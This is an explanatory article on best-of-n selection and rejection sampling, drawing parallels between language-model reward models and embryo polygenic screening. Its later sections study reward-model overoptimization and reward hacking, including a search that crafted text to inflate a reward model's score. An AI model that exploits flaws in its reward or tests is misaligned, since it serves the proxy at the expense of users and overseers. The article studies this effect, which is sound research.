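| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 points |

The 2024 experiment had a gap of about 42 points at 100 samples. Better judging could explain the improvement, but so could the difference in problems or a model that is right more often, which gives the judge an easier task.

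Selecting by a poor score can be worse than not selecting. In another experiment, Hariri and colleagues tested 20 model configurations on 120 older competition problems. The most accurate configuration solved 75.6% of the problems with a single response, and at least one of its 80 responses was correct for 91.7% of them. Voting among the responses raised accuracy to 78.3%, while choosing the response whose words had the highest average log probability under the model lowered it to 65.8%.

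On programming tasks, the gap is smaller when the selector has useful evidence. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of software bugs. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. A procedure that filtered the attempts and then compared the survivors in pairs, without seeing the final tests, solved 76.4%, achieving 78% of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

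Small models are poor at judging their own work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares the model's own judgment with a majority vote on mathematics questions, for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the two disagreed and exactly one was right, the model's judgment was right in 4% to 33% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The largest model disagreed with the vote on only 32 questions in all, so its figures are rough.

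Fiction has no correct answers to count, so researchers measure win rates. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose the best of n drafts they had written, and GPT-5.2 compared the choice with a single draft. The chosen draft won more than half the time from n = 2 onward, and its win rate rose with n. Because GPT-5.2 judged the drafts instead of human readers, the experiment can't rule out that GPT-5.2 and the models choosing the drafts both favor something readers would not.

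### Another sample or a better reward model

Each extra candidate takes computing time to generate and score, even if the developer discards it. Reasoning models can need a lot of that time. In the experiment on recent competition problems, 16% of the high-effort responses from gpt-oss-20b reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

Sampling a cheap model repeatedly can still cost less than using an expensive one once. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues calculated that five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. However, they counted a bug as solved if any of the five attempts fixed it. A developer without a test that identifies the right attempt would fix less than 29.6% of the bugs.

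The gain formula makes it possible to express extra samples as an improvement in accuracy. Starting from a reward model with an accuracy of 0.50, doubling the number of candidates has the same effect as the following increases:

| Doubling the candidates | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|
| From 10 to 20 | 0.61 |
| From 100 to 200 | 0.55 |
| From 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.53 |

Matching the gain from doubling the number of samples takes a considerably better reward model at ten candidates, but only a slightly better one at 1,000. The developer also pays to train the reward model only once, while extra samples add to the cost of every prompt. Suppose a sample costs a tenth of a cent and the developer expects a million prompts. Going from 100 to 200 samples would cost another $100,000. A reward model with an accuracy of 0.55 is the better purchase if its training and any extra running costs total less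 than that.

Experiments on hard problems support improving selection over adding samples even more strongly than the formula does. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers only rose from 37.87% to 37.99%. Using a larger model to write the candidates raised coverage by 2.8 points but did not clearly improve selected accuracy. Sunkaraneni and colleagues instead kept a fixed set of attempts by another Qwen3.6 model and gave the selector more information about the software, which raised the share of the available improvement that the selector captured from 24% to 40%.

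A developer can also spend the money on judging the same candidates repeatedly. If a judge prefers a right response to a wrong one with probability ½ + d, and its votes are independent, the majority of k votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2kd²). The extra information in the software experiment raised d from 0.04 to 0.09. Under this bound, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% on one such pair would take about 940 votes at d = 0.04 and about 185 at d = 0.09. Real judges may do worse, because repeated votes don't correct an error that a judge makes every time.

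Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyze the tradeoff between more samples and a better score without assuming normal distributions. They bound how far the win rate of best-of-n can fall below that of a better model. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the kind of response the better model would give. The other is n times the pairwise error, which is the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The factor n appears because selection can make a misjudged response up to n times as likely. A developer who doubles the number of samples must halve the pairwise error to keep this second part the same.

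Sriraman and Block prove that when n is well chosen, no method that only samples and scores can offer a much better guarantee than best-of-n. But the guarantee covers the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the responses that selection will pick. Under the normal model, a score with an accuracy of 0.5 misorders a third of all pairs, so the bound gives no guarantee even with three candidates, while the win rate in the earlier table rises to 89%. How much a developer can gain from a large n therefore depends on where the reward model makes mistakes as well as how many it makes.

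## Rejecting bad candidates compared with picking the best one

People who care more about avoiding a bad outcome than getting the best one can use rejection sampling, which accepts any candidate that passes a cutoff. A clinic can do this with disease scores, and a developer does it by sampling programs until one passes its tests. Rejection sampling and best-of-n can give very different results, even with the same candidates and score.

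### Disease as a threshold on a continuous scale

Height varies by degree, but a person either develops schizophrenia or does not. Geneticists connect the two kinds of trait with the liability threshold model. It assumes that everyone has a liability, an unobserved sum of genetic and environmental risk factors that is normally distributed across the population, and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold develop the disease. If 5% of the population develop it, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. For a disease score, r² is the share of the variance in liability that the score explains.

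A small shift in liability can prevent many cases, because most people beyond a high threshold are only just beyond it. Lencz and colleagues illustrate this with IQ. Choosing the best of five embryos gains about 2.5 points on average. Suppose that an IQ below 70 counts as cognitive impairment. Of the people below 70, 33.5% score between 67.5 and 70, so raising everyone by 2.5 points would remove 33.5% of cases. The same shift has different effects at other cutoffs:

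| IQ cutoff | Share below it | Share after a 2.5-point gain | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 43.4% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| 85 | 15.9% | 12.2% | 23% | 3.7 points |
| 70 | 2.28% | 1.51% | 33.5% | 0.76 points |
| 55 | 0.135% | 0.077% | 43% | 0.06 points |

The relative reduction is the share of cases that selection prevents, and the absolute reduction is the fall in risk in percentage points. As the condition becomes rarer, the relative reduction grows but the absolute reduction shrinks.

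The value of preventing a case depends on the cutoff. A child with an IQ of 71 instead of 68.5 is above the usual cutoff of 70 for intellectual disability but probably has much the same difficulties. Lencz and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic thresholds can be partly arbitrary, in which case the benefit to health may be smaller than the fall in diagnoses.

### Excluding high scores or choosing the lowest

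Lencz and colleagues applied the model to a couple with five embryos, all capable of live birth. They compared high-risk exclusion, which rejects embryos with scores in the top 2% of the population, and lowest-risk prioritization, which picks the embryo with the lowest score. If exclusion would reject every embryo, the clinic picks one at random.

In 2021, the best polygenic scores for most diseases explained at most about 10% of the variance in liability. At that accuracy, excluding high-scoring embryos reduced the relative risk of disease by less than 10% at every prevalence the researchers tried. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduced the relative risk by about half for diseases that affect 5% of people or fewer. Even with two embryos, choosing the one with the lower score often reduced it by about 20%.

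Excluding high-scoring embryos lowers the average risk so little because few of the people who fall ill have extreme scores. For a disease with a prevalence of 5% and a score explaining 10% of the variance, people in the top 2% of scores have a risk of about 18% but account for only about 7% of cases. Capalbo and colleagues point out that, whatever the cutoff, most people who fall ill have scores on the low-risk side. With a cutoff at the top 2%, fewer than one in ten couples with five embryos would have any to exclude. Having more embryos would hardly help, because removing the top 2% could lower the average risk only from 5% to about 4.7%.

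A stricter cutoff works better, up to a point. The benefit of exclusion peaks when the clinic rejects roughly the highest quarter to half of scores. Beyond that, it more often rejects all five embryos and has to pick one at random. If it instead picked the embryo with the lowest score in those cases, tightening the cutoff would gradually turn exclusion into lowest-risk prioritization.

The researchers checked these predictions on simulated embryos. They used DNA from about 900 patients and 1,600 healthy people for schizophrenia, and from about 150 patients and 100 healthy people for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. For each disease, they paired people at random into 5,000 couples and simulated up to 20 embryos per couple. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score out of five reduced the predicted risk of either disease by up to about 45%, while excluding the top 2% again reduced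 it very little. As in the simulations of height and IQ, the researchers assumed a level of accuracy for the score.

### What the reductions mean for a couple

Lencz and colleagues calculate that choosing the embryo with the lowest of five risk scores reduces the relative risk of schizophrenia by 52%, assuming a prevalence of about 1% and a score that explains 8% of the variance. In absolute terms, the child's chance of avoiding the disease rises from 99% to 99.5%. About 190 couples would have to make this choice to prevent one case.

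More than 20% of Americans develop type 2 diabetes during their lives. A relative reduction of 43% would lower the absolute risk by more than 8 percentage points, preventing one case for about every 12 couples. This estimate assumes a future score that captures everything common genetic variants can explain.

Selection reduces absolute risk more for couples with a family history. In one of the paper's examples, a disease has 5% prevalence and one parent is affected, so a random embryo has a 10% risk. Choosing the embryo with the lowest of five risk scores reduces that to 5.8%. The relative reduction is close to that for an average couple, but the absolute reduction is almost twice as large.

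In *What's the use?*, a commentary on the study, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) argue that the more effective rule may be less acceptable. They expect parents to be willing to avoid disease but reluctant to choose the "best" embryo. They base this on American attitudes to gene editing, which may not apply to screening. Parents may also see little difference between the rules when the score predicts a disease, because choosing the "best" embryo then means choosing the one with the lowest predicted risk.

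### Cutoffs when candidates are unlimited

Unlike a clinic, a developer can keep sampling until a response passes. Suppose the developer accepts only responses in the top fraction α of what the reference model would write. Each draw passes with probability α, so the search takes 1/α draws on average. Every acceptable response becomes 1/α times as likely as under the reference model and every other response becomes impossible, so the KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/α).

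If the scores are normally distributed and a fraction α of responses score above the cutoff, the accepted response scores on average φ(z)/α standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean and φ is the standard normal density. For α = 0.1, the cutoff is 1.28 and the average score is 1.75.

| Rule | Average draws | Selection intensity | KL divergence | Win rate by score |
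|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first response in the top 10% | 10 | 1.75 | 2.30 nats | 95% |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 nats | 91% |
| Best of 26 | 26 | 1.98 | 2.30 nats | 96% |

With the same average number of draws, the cutoff gives a higher score than best-of-10. It stops as soon as a response in the top 10% appears, and uses the saved draws on prompts where one takes longer to find. Best-of-10 always draws ten, and in 35% of batches none of them reaches the top 10%. However, the cutoff makes the number of draws unpredictable, and 12% of searches take more than 20.

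At the same KL divergence, however, best-of-26 scores higher than the cutoff. The cutoff treats a response at the 91st percentile the same as one at the 99.9th, while best-of-n favors the higher one. Beirami and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The cutoff suits a developer who mainly wants to save computing time, and best-of-n suits one who wants to keep the model's behavior close to the original.

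The straight-line argument behind the gain formula holds for any rule that uses only the score, so for both rules the gain in true value is the selection intensity times r × σ. But to use a cutoff, the developer also has to estimate where the top 10% begins for each prompt, because rewards are comparable only within a prompt, and that estimate requires samples.

The cutoff rule is a special case of the statistical method called rejection sampling. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, rejection sampling accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a target distribution. Under the cutoff rule, that probability is always 1 or 0.

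### Sampling until a test passes

Tests of programs and answers usually return only pass or fail. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are right, and a test passes all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 right and 35 wrong ones pass, so 89.6% of the passing answers are right (300/335). Drawing more samples does not change this percentage, because each accepted answer is a random draw from the answers that pass.

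Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for up to n attempts:

P(right answer) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here s is the chance that a sample passes, and a is the chance that it passes and is right. In the example, s is 0.335 and a is 0.30.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 3.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 77.9% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
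| 10 | 88.0% | 10.3% | 1.7% |
| Unlimited | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |

More attempts make it less likely that nothing passes, but they can't raise the chance of success above a/s. A checker for formal mathematical proofs avoids this ceiling because it accepts no wrong proofs. If it rejects some right ones, the developer only has to draw more samples. But if a test also passes wrong answers, rejecting right ones lowers the ceiling. If the test in the example passed only half of the right answers, an accepted answer would be right 81% of the time.

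The ceiling also falls as questions get harder. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the model's ability and the test's error rate to derive the share of passing answers that are wrong. With the same 5% error rate, a passing answer is right 51% of the time if the model answers correctly in 5% of attempts, and 17% of the time if it does in 1%.

### Weak models and hard tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests to accept programs and much more extensive tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

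Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, so even unlimited resampling could not close the gap. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, so better tests would help weak models in particular.

Iyengar found what looks like the opposite on HumanEval, where the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more often, but it makes so few that most of its passing programs are still right. A developer who switches to a stronger model can't assume that the tests will pass the same share of wrong programs as before.

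Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs accepted after many attempts are more likely to be wrong. For any single task, the share of accepted programs that are wrong stays constant, but easy tasks pass early and leave the hard ones. Their simplified simulation of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, shows how quickly this happens. It assumes 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of attempts at these are correct. The other 42% are hard, and only 13% of attempts at these are correct. The test accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

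| Attempt that first passes | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1st | 16% |
| 2nd | 42% |
| 3rd | 58% |
| 4th | 62% |

If a wrong program does no more harm than no program, the developer should keep trying. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, given these numbers. If it does more than about five times as much harm, even one attempt is not worth making. In experiments with real programs, Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit and found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. It varied widely between models when the harm was smaller.

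### How often real tests are wrong

Tests written by professional developers also let wrong programs through. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs from the previous section. In that study, 7.8% of the fixes that passed the tests were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) created plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 submissions that had passed before.

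Some of those rejected submissions may have been correct. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 53 of the 500 tasks initially received new tests that required details of one specific solution. The researchers revised or removed these tests before the main count, but a stricter test can still reject a valid alternative. The error rate of the original tests is therefore uncertain.

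Extra votes from language models used as judges help only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one barely changed the success rate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the same change added 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

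### When the top score beats a pass mark

With many candidates, the success rate of a pass mark approaches the average accuracy of all the answers that pass, while the success rate of best-of-n approaches the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers. Best-of-n therefore does better if accuracy keeps rising up to the highest scores, and worse if the highest-scoring answers are persuasive mistakes.

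In Iyengar's data, picking the highest-scoring answer worked better than accepting answers by judges' verdicts on MATH-500, but worse on GPQA. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score from many imperfect judges and reward models was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers accepted by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict.

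The best pass mark also depends on the number of candidates. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding system on SWE-bench Verified, a language model estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt per bug, submitting every fix solved 32.5% of bugs. Submitting only fixes rated above 50% solved 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

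## Why the chosen candidate falls short of its score

A candidate can score highest because it is good, because the score overestimates it, or both. Picking the top score favors both, so the winner is usually better than average but falls short of its score. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to best-of-n, where each extra response is another chance for the reward model to score a response too highly.

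### Splitting a high score into value and luck

Suppose each score is the true value plus an independent error that averages zero. If the unit is the standard deviation of the true value, the true value has a variance of 1, and an accuracy of 0.5 requires the error to have a variance of 3. The score then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

The highest of 100 scores averages 2.5 standard deviations (5 units) above the mean. By the regression line behind the gain formula, the winner's expected true value is only 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.25 units above average, and the other 3.75 units are error. True value therefore accounts for a quarter of the winner's lead, the same share it contributes to the variance of the scores (r²). Anyone who took the score at face value would expect four times the actual improvement.

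The winner also falls short of the best candidate available. The highest true value among 100 candidates averages 2.5 units above the mean, twice as far above it as the winner's true value.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average.

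In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the decision maker's average disappointment. With ten options, it rises to 1.54. The disappointment equals i(n) in both cases because the ranking reflects only error. Similarly, if all of a language model's responses to a prompt were equally good, the highest-scoring of ten would still score 1.54 standard deviations above average, but the user would gain nothing from the selection.

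The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one standard deviation of the estimates apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after learning of an error in their simulation.

Errors that all the options share do less harm. If a laboratory overestimates the family part of the polygenic score for a couple's embryos, every embryo's score is too high by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

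The curse doesn't depend on normal distributions, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Which option is B depends only on the true values, not on luck in the estimates, so B's overestimate averages zero. A's average overestimate therefore can't be negative.

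*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that picking the highest estimate may still be the best available choice, even though the estimate is a poor forecast of the result. Researchers often overlook this. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science* used an evaluation method prone to the winner's curse.

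### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker knew beforehand. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, this means pulling the estimate toward the average true value of such options:

corrected estimate = mean + α × (estimate − mean)

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_value)²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example with 100 candidates, the error variance is three times the variance of true value, so α is 1/4 and the winner's lead shrinks from 5 units to 1.25. When a score equals true value plus independent error, α equals r².

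The corrected estimate for a given score is the average true value of all candidates with that score. Selecting on the score adds no information about the winner's true value beyond the score itself, so the estimate stays right on average after selection.

When every candidate has the same α, shrinkage improves the forecast but preserves the candidates' order, so the choice stays the same. When some scores are less reliable than others, shrinkage can change the choice too. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and each is labeled with that count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These nine labels range from 36 to 60, so the box labeled 60 looks best, though it holds five fewer coins than the box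 labeled 50.

Someone who knew only that such boxes hold 45 coins on average could work out what to do. The dice add an error with a standard deviation of about 8 coins. If the true counts have a standard deviation of less than about 6 coins, the estimate of 60 shrinks to below 50 and the reliable box is the better choice.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay from February 2026, simulates a similar choice between charitable programs. The programs' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The estimates for well-studied programs have errors with a standard deviation of 50, and those for speculative programs have errors four times as large. A speculative program has the highest estimate 93% of the time, although speculative programs are no better on average. Choosing only among the well-studied programs would save nearly twice as many lives. Under Smith and Winkler's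 formula, α is 0.8 for the well-studied programs and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative program's estimate has to be four times as far above average for the program to be equally promising.

A laboratory scores all of a couple's embryos with the same weights, so the scores should be about equally reliable, and shrinkage should rarely change which embryo ranks first. A reward model's scores may vary more in reliability. If they are less reliable for unusual responses than for responses like those in the training data, the scores of unusual responses need more shrinkage, and an unusual response that ranked first could fall below another.

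Ben-Haim objects that decision makers often don't know the distributions the method requires. This is a serious problem for a one-off business decision, but less so for embryo screening and reward models, because geneticists can measure how well a score predicts differences between grown siblings, and a developer can check a sample of responses against a more trustworthy judgment. A poor correction can also make an estimate less accurate. In simulations of randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the bias is largest when data are noisy and the options nearly tied. When one option is clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate is often more accurate, because the correction adds noise.

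### The test on 28 families

Polygenic height predictions in centimeters usually already include the shrinkage. Karavani and colleagues converted scores to heights by regression, which gives the average height of people with a given score. So their predicted gain of about 2.5 cm from choosing the top-scoring of five embryos estimates the actual gain, provided the regression also holds between siblings.

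The researchers checked such forecasts against the measured heights in their 28 families of grown siblings, which had between 3 and 20 children each.

| Child with the highest height score | Result |
|---|---|
| Tallest in the family | 7 of 28 families |
| Shorter than the family average | 5 of 28 families |
| Average shortfall from the tallest sibling | about 3.0 cm (theory: 3.1 cm) |

On average, the top-scoring children were taller than their family's mean by about as much as the theory predicted. In individual families, the top-scoring child ranged from shorter than the mean to about 10 cm taller.

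In five of the 28 families, the top scorer was shorter than the family average. With ten children and the sibling accuracy of 0.45 given earlier, the normal model gives this a chance of about 22%, or six families in 28, so the five families are not evidence against the score. The test is rough, though, because there are only 28 families and heights vary so much between siblings that the average gain has a margin of error of about 1.5 cm either way. The data can rule out a gain of zero but can't distinguish 2.5 cm from 3.5 cm.

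### One child and the average of many

Karavani and colleagues also calculated how far a single child could end up from the prediction. The range that should contain the child's adult trait 95% of the time is:

prediction ± 1.96 × σ × √(1 − r²)

If height has a standard deviation of 6 cm and the score explains 24.3% of the variance, the 95% range for the chosen embryo's adult height extends about 10 cm on either side of the prediction. Without a score, it would extend about 12 cm. Selection moves the range up by 2 or 3 cm but leaves it nearly as wide.

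A better score helps only up to a point, because genes don't determine everything. Karavani and colleagues consider a couple of average height who choose among ten embryos using a future score that explains 40% of the variance in height. They assume that the score and the parents' heights together capture the entire genetic contribution. The predicted height of a son is about 180 cm, with a range of 175 to 185 cm, compared with 166 to 186 cm without selection. For IQ, they assume a score that explains 15% of the variance, more than three times as much as the one they tested. The predicted IQ is 106, with a range of about 88 to 125, and the child still has about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

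Averaging the results of many choices reduces the uncertainty, because independent errors partly cancel out. The margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices. The table shows this for children with a predicted gain of 2.4 cm under the 2019 height score.

| Number of children | 95% range for their average height, relative to no selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | −7.8 to +12.6 cm |
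| 100 | +1.4 to +3.4 cm |
| 10,000 | +2.3 to +2.5 cm |

A couple usually makes this choice once or twice and lives with the result. A developer whose system answers millions of prompts is much closer to the bottom row. Many of the selected responses will be worse than a random draw, but the average improvement is predictable, and a user who gets a bad response can often ask again.

However, a user who asks one important question and acts on the answer is in much the same position as the couple. Averaging also removes only independent errors, so if a reward model overrates long responses to every prompt, averaging over a million prompts will not cancel that out.

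### The gap between reward and quality

In experiments on reward models, researchers need something to stand in for true quality. They call its score the gold reward, and the score used for selection the proxy reward. The winner's curse implies that the gap between the two should widen as n increases. In the example with an accuracy of 0.5, measured in standard deviations of true value:

| Candidates (n) | Winner's score above average | Winner's true value above average | Overestimate |
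|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The overestimate more than doubles between 10 and 10,000 candidates, but the chosen candidate's true value also keeps rising, and its true lead over the average candidate remains a quarter of its lead in score. A widening gap between score and true value therefore does not by itself show that selection has started to do harm.

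Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this gap for language model responses. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward, which stood in for a response's true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used these to select the best of n responses, with n as high as 60,000 in one test. As n grew, the proxy reward increasingly exceeded the gold reward. The gap was almost the same for responses from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters as for those from one with 6 billion.

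Gao and colleagues explain part of the gap with the same formula as Smith and Winkler. If the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold reward rises by α = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy reward.

### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen and call the simplest "regressional". Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They write that this effect "cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure has such a difference. Shrinkage corrects the forecast of the chosen candidate's quality but doesn't improve the candidate.

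*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the classification, objects that this effect isn't Goodhart's law. It argues that if taller basketball players are better on average at every height, height is as good a guide among very tall players as among others. The correlation is weaker within a narrow range of scores: an overall correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.23 among the top-scoring 10% of candidates. But the regression line stays the same, and a higher score still means a higher expected true value. The objection is right that the relationship still holds, which is a good reason to distinguish this effect from cases where more selection makes the outcome worse.

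Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that normal errors alone can't cause such a reversal. If the score is the true value plus an independent normal error, the slope of expected true value against score is:

slope = variance of true value among candidates with that score / variance of the error

Neither variance can be negative, so the slope can't be either, even if the true values aren't normally distributed. When score and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, the slope is also constant. The gain formula then holds at every n, and a larger n never lowers the expected true value.

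## When more candidates make the outcome worse

When scores and true values are jointly normal, adding candidates never lowers the expected gain over a random pick, but real scores may behave differently among the highest-scoring candidates. If the score occasionally contains an enormous error unrelated to true value, adding candidates makes the winner more likely to be the one with the largest error, and the gain can shrink to zero. If the highest scores go to poor candidates, the gain can turn negative.

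### Rare, enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Financial returns are an example. The normal distribution is light-tailed because its chance of exceeding x falls faster than any exponential.

Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, while the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, about one has a true value above 3.1 and about one has an error above 10. Among a million candidates, these thresholds rise to 4.8 and 100. The top scorer of the million almost certainly ranks first because of its error. Since errors are independent of true values, that candidate's expected true value is little higher than a random candidate's.

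Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They take a score that is the sum of the true value and an independent error, keep only candidates that score above a cutoff, and raise the cutoff without limit. The average true value of the remaining candidates then returns to the average of all candidates, provided that:

- the true value has a finite mean;
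- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than a heavy tail, which means that when two errors add up to a very large total, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it;
- the true value has a much lighter tail than the error, so that t^p × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

The theorem describes a cutoff, as in rejection sampling, but it also applies to best-of-n, where the second-highest score in the batch acts as the cutoff. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from all possible responses that score above it. The cutoff keeps rising as n grows.

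Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors have light tails, the expected true value rises without limit as selection gets stronger. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true value, that true values have no upper limit, and that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this last condition.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In an example from the same paper, true values are standard normal. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average are scored with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and all others are scored exactly. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every true value, yet the very highest scores go almost entirely to the candidates near the average.

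Heavy tails also make a small KL divergence less reassuring. Suppose rewards followed the 1/x³ rule above, and training made rewards over 1,000 appear once in 1,000 responses instead of once in a billion. The mean reward would rise by about 1.5 points, but the divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.013 nats. If rewards were normal with the same standard deviation, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 1.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. This is more of a problem for training than for best-of-n, whose divergence can't exceed a limit set by n.

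### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The rewards for the written texts were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify, but the written texts are more like what a developer would select from.

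Random sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so the researchers also ran a search program that altered texts to raise Starling's reward. The best text it found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write this text that making it do so 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. This would have raised the mean reward by about 0.02.

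Given these tests, the two models probably don't have heavy-tailed errors, at least among errors common enough to show up in 16,000 responses. But experiments from 2022 had shown true value falling, which light-tailed, independent errors can't cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that mislead a reward model also make a response worse.

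### When the highest scores go to poor responses

For example, suppose a response's true value equals its score percentile u up to 0.95 and is zero above that. The score then predicts value perfectly except in the top 5%, where the responses are worthless.

Multiplying the true value by the winner's density, n × uⁿ⁻¹, and integrating from 0 to 0.95 gives:

expected true value = n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1)

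| Candidates (n) | Winner's average percentile | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 51% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 |

The expected true value peaks at four candidates. This is the hacking threshold, beyond which the true value falls while the score still rises. With 14 or more candidates, the chooser would do better to pick at random.

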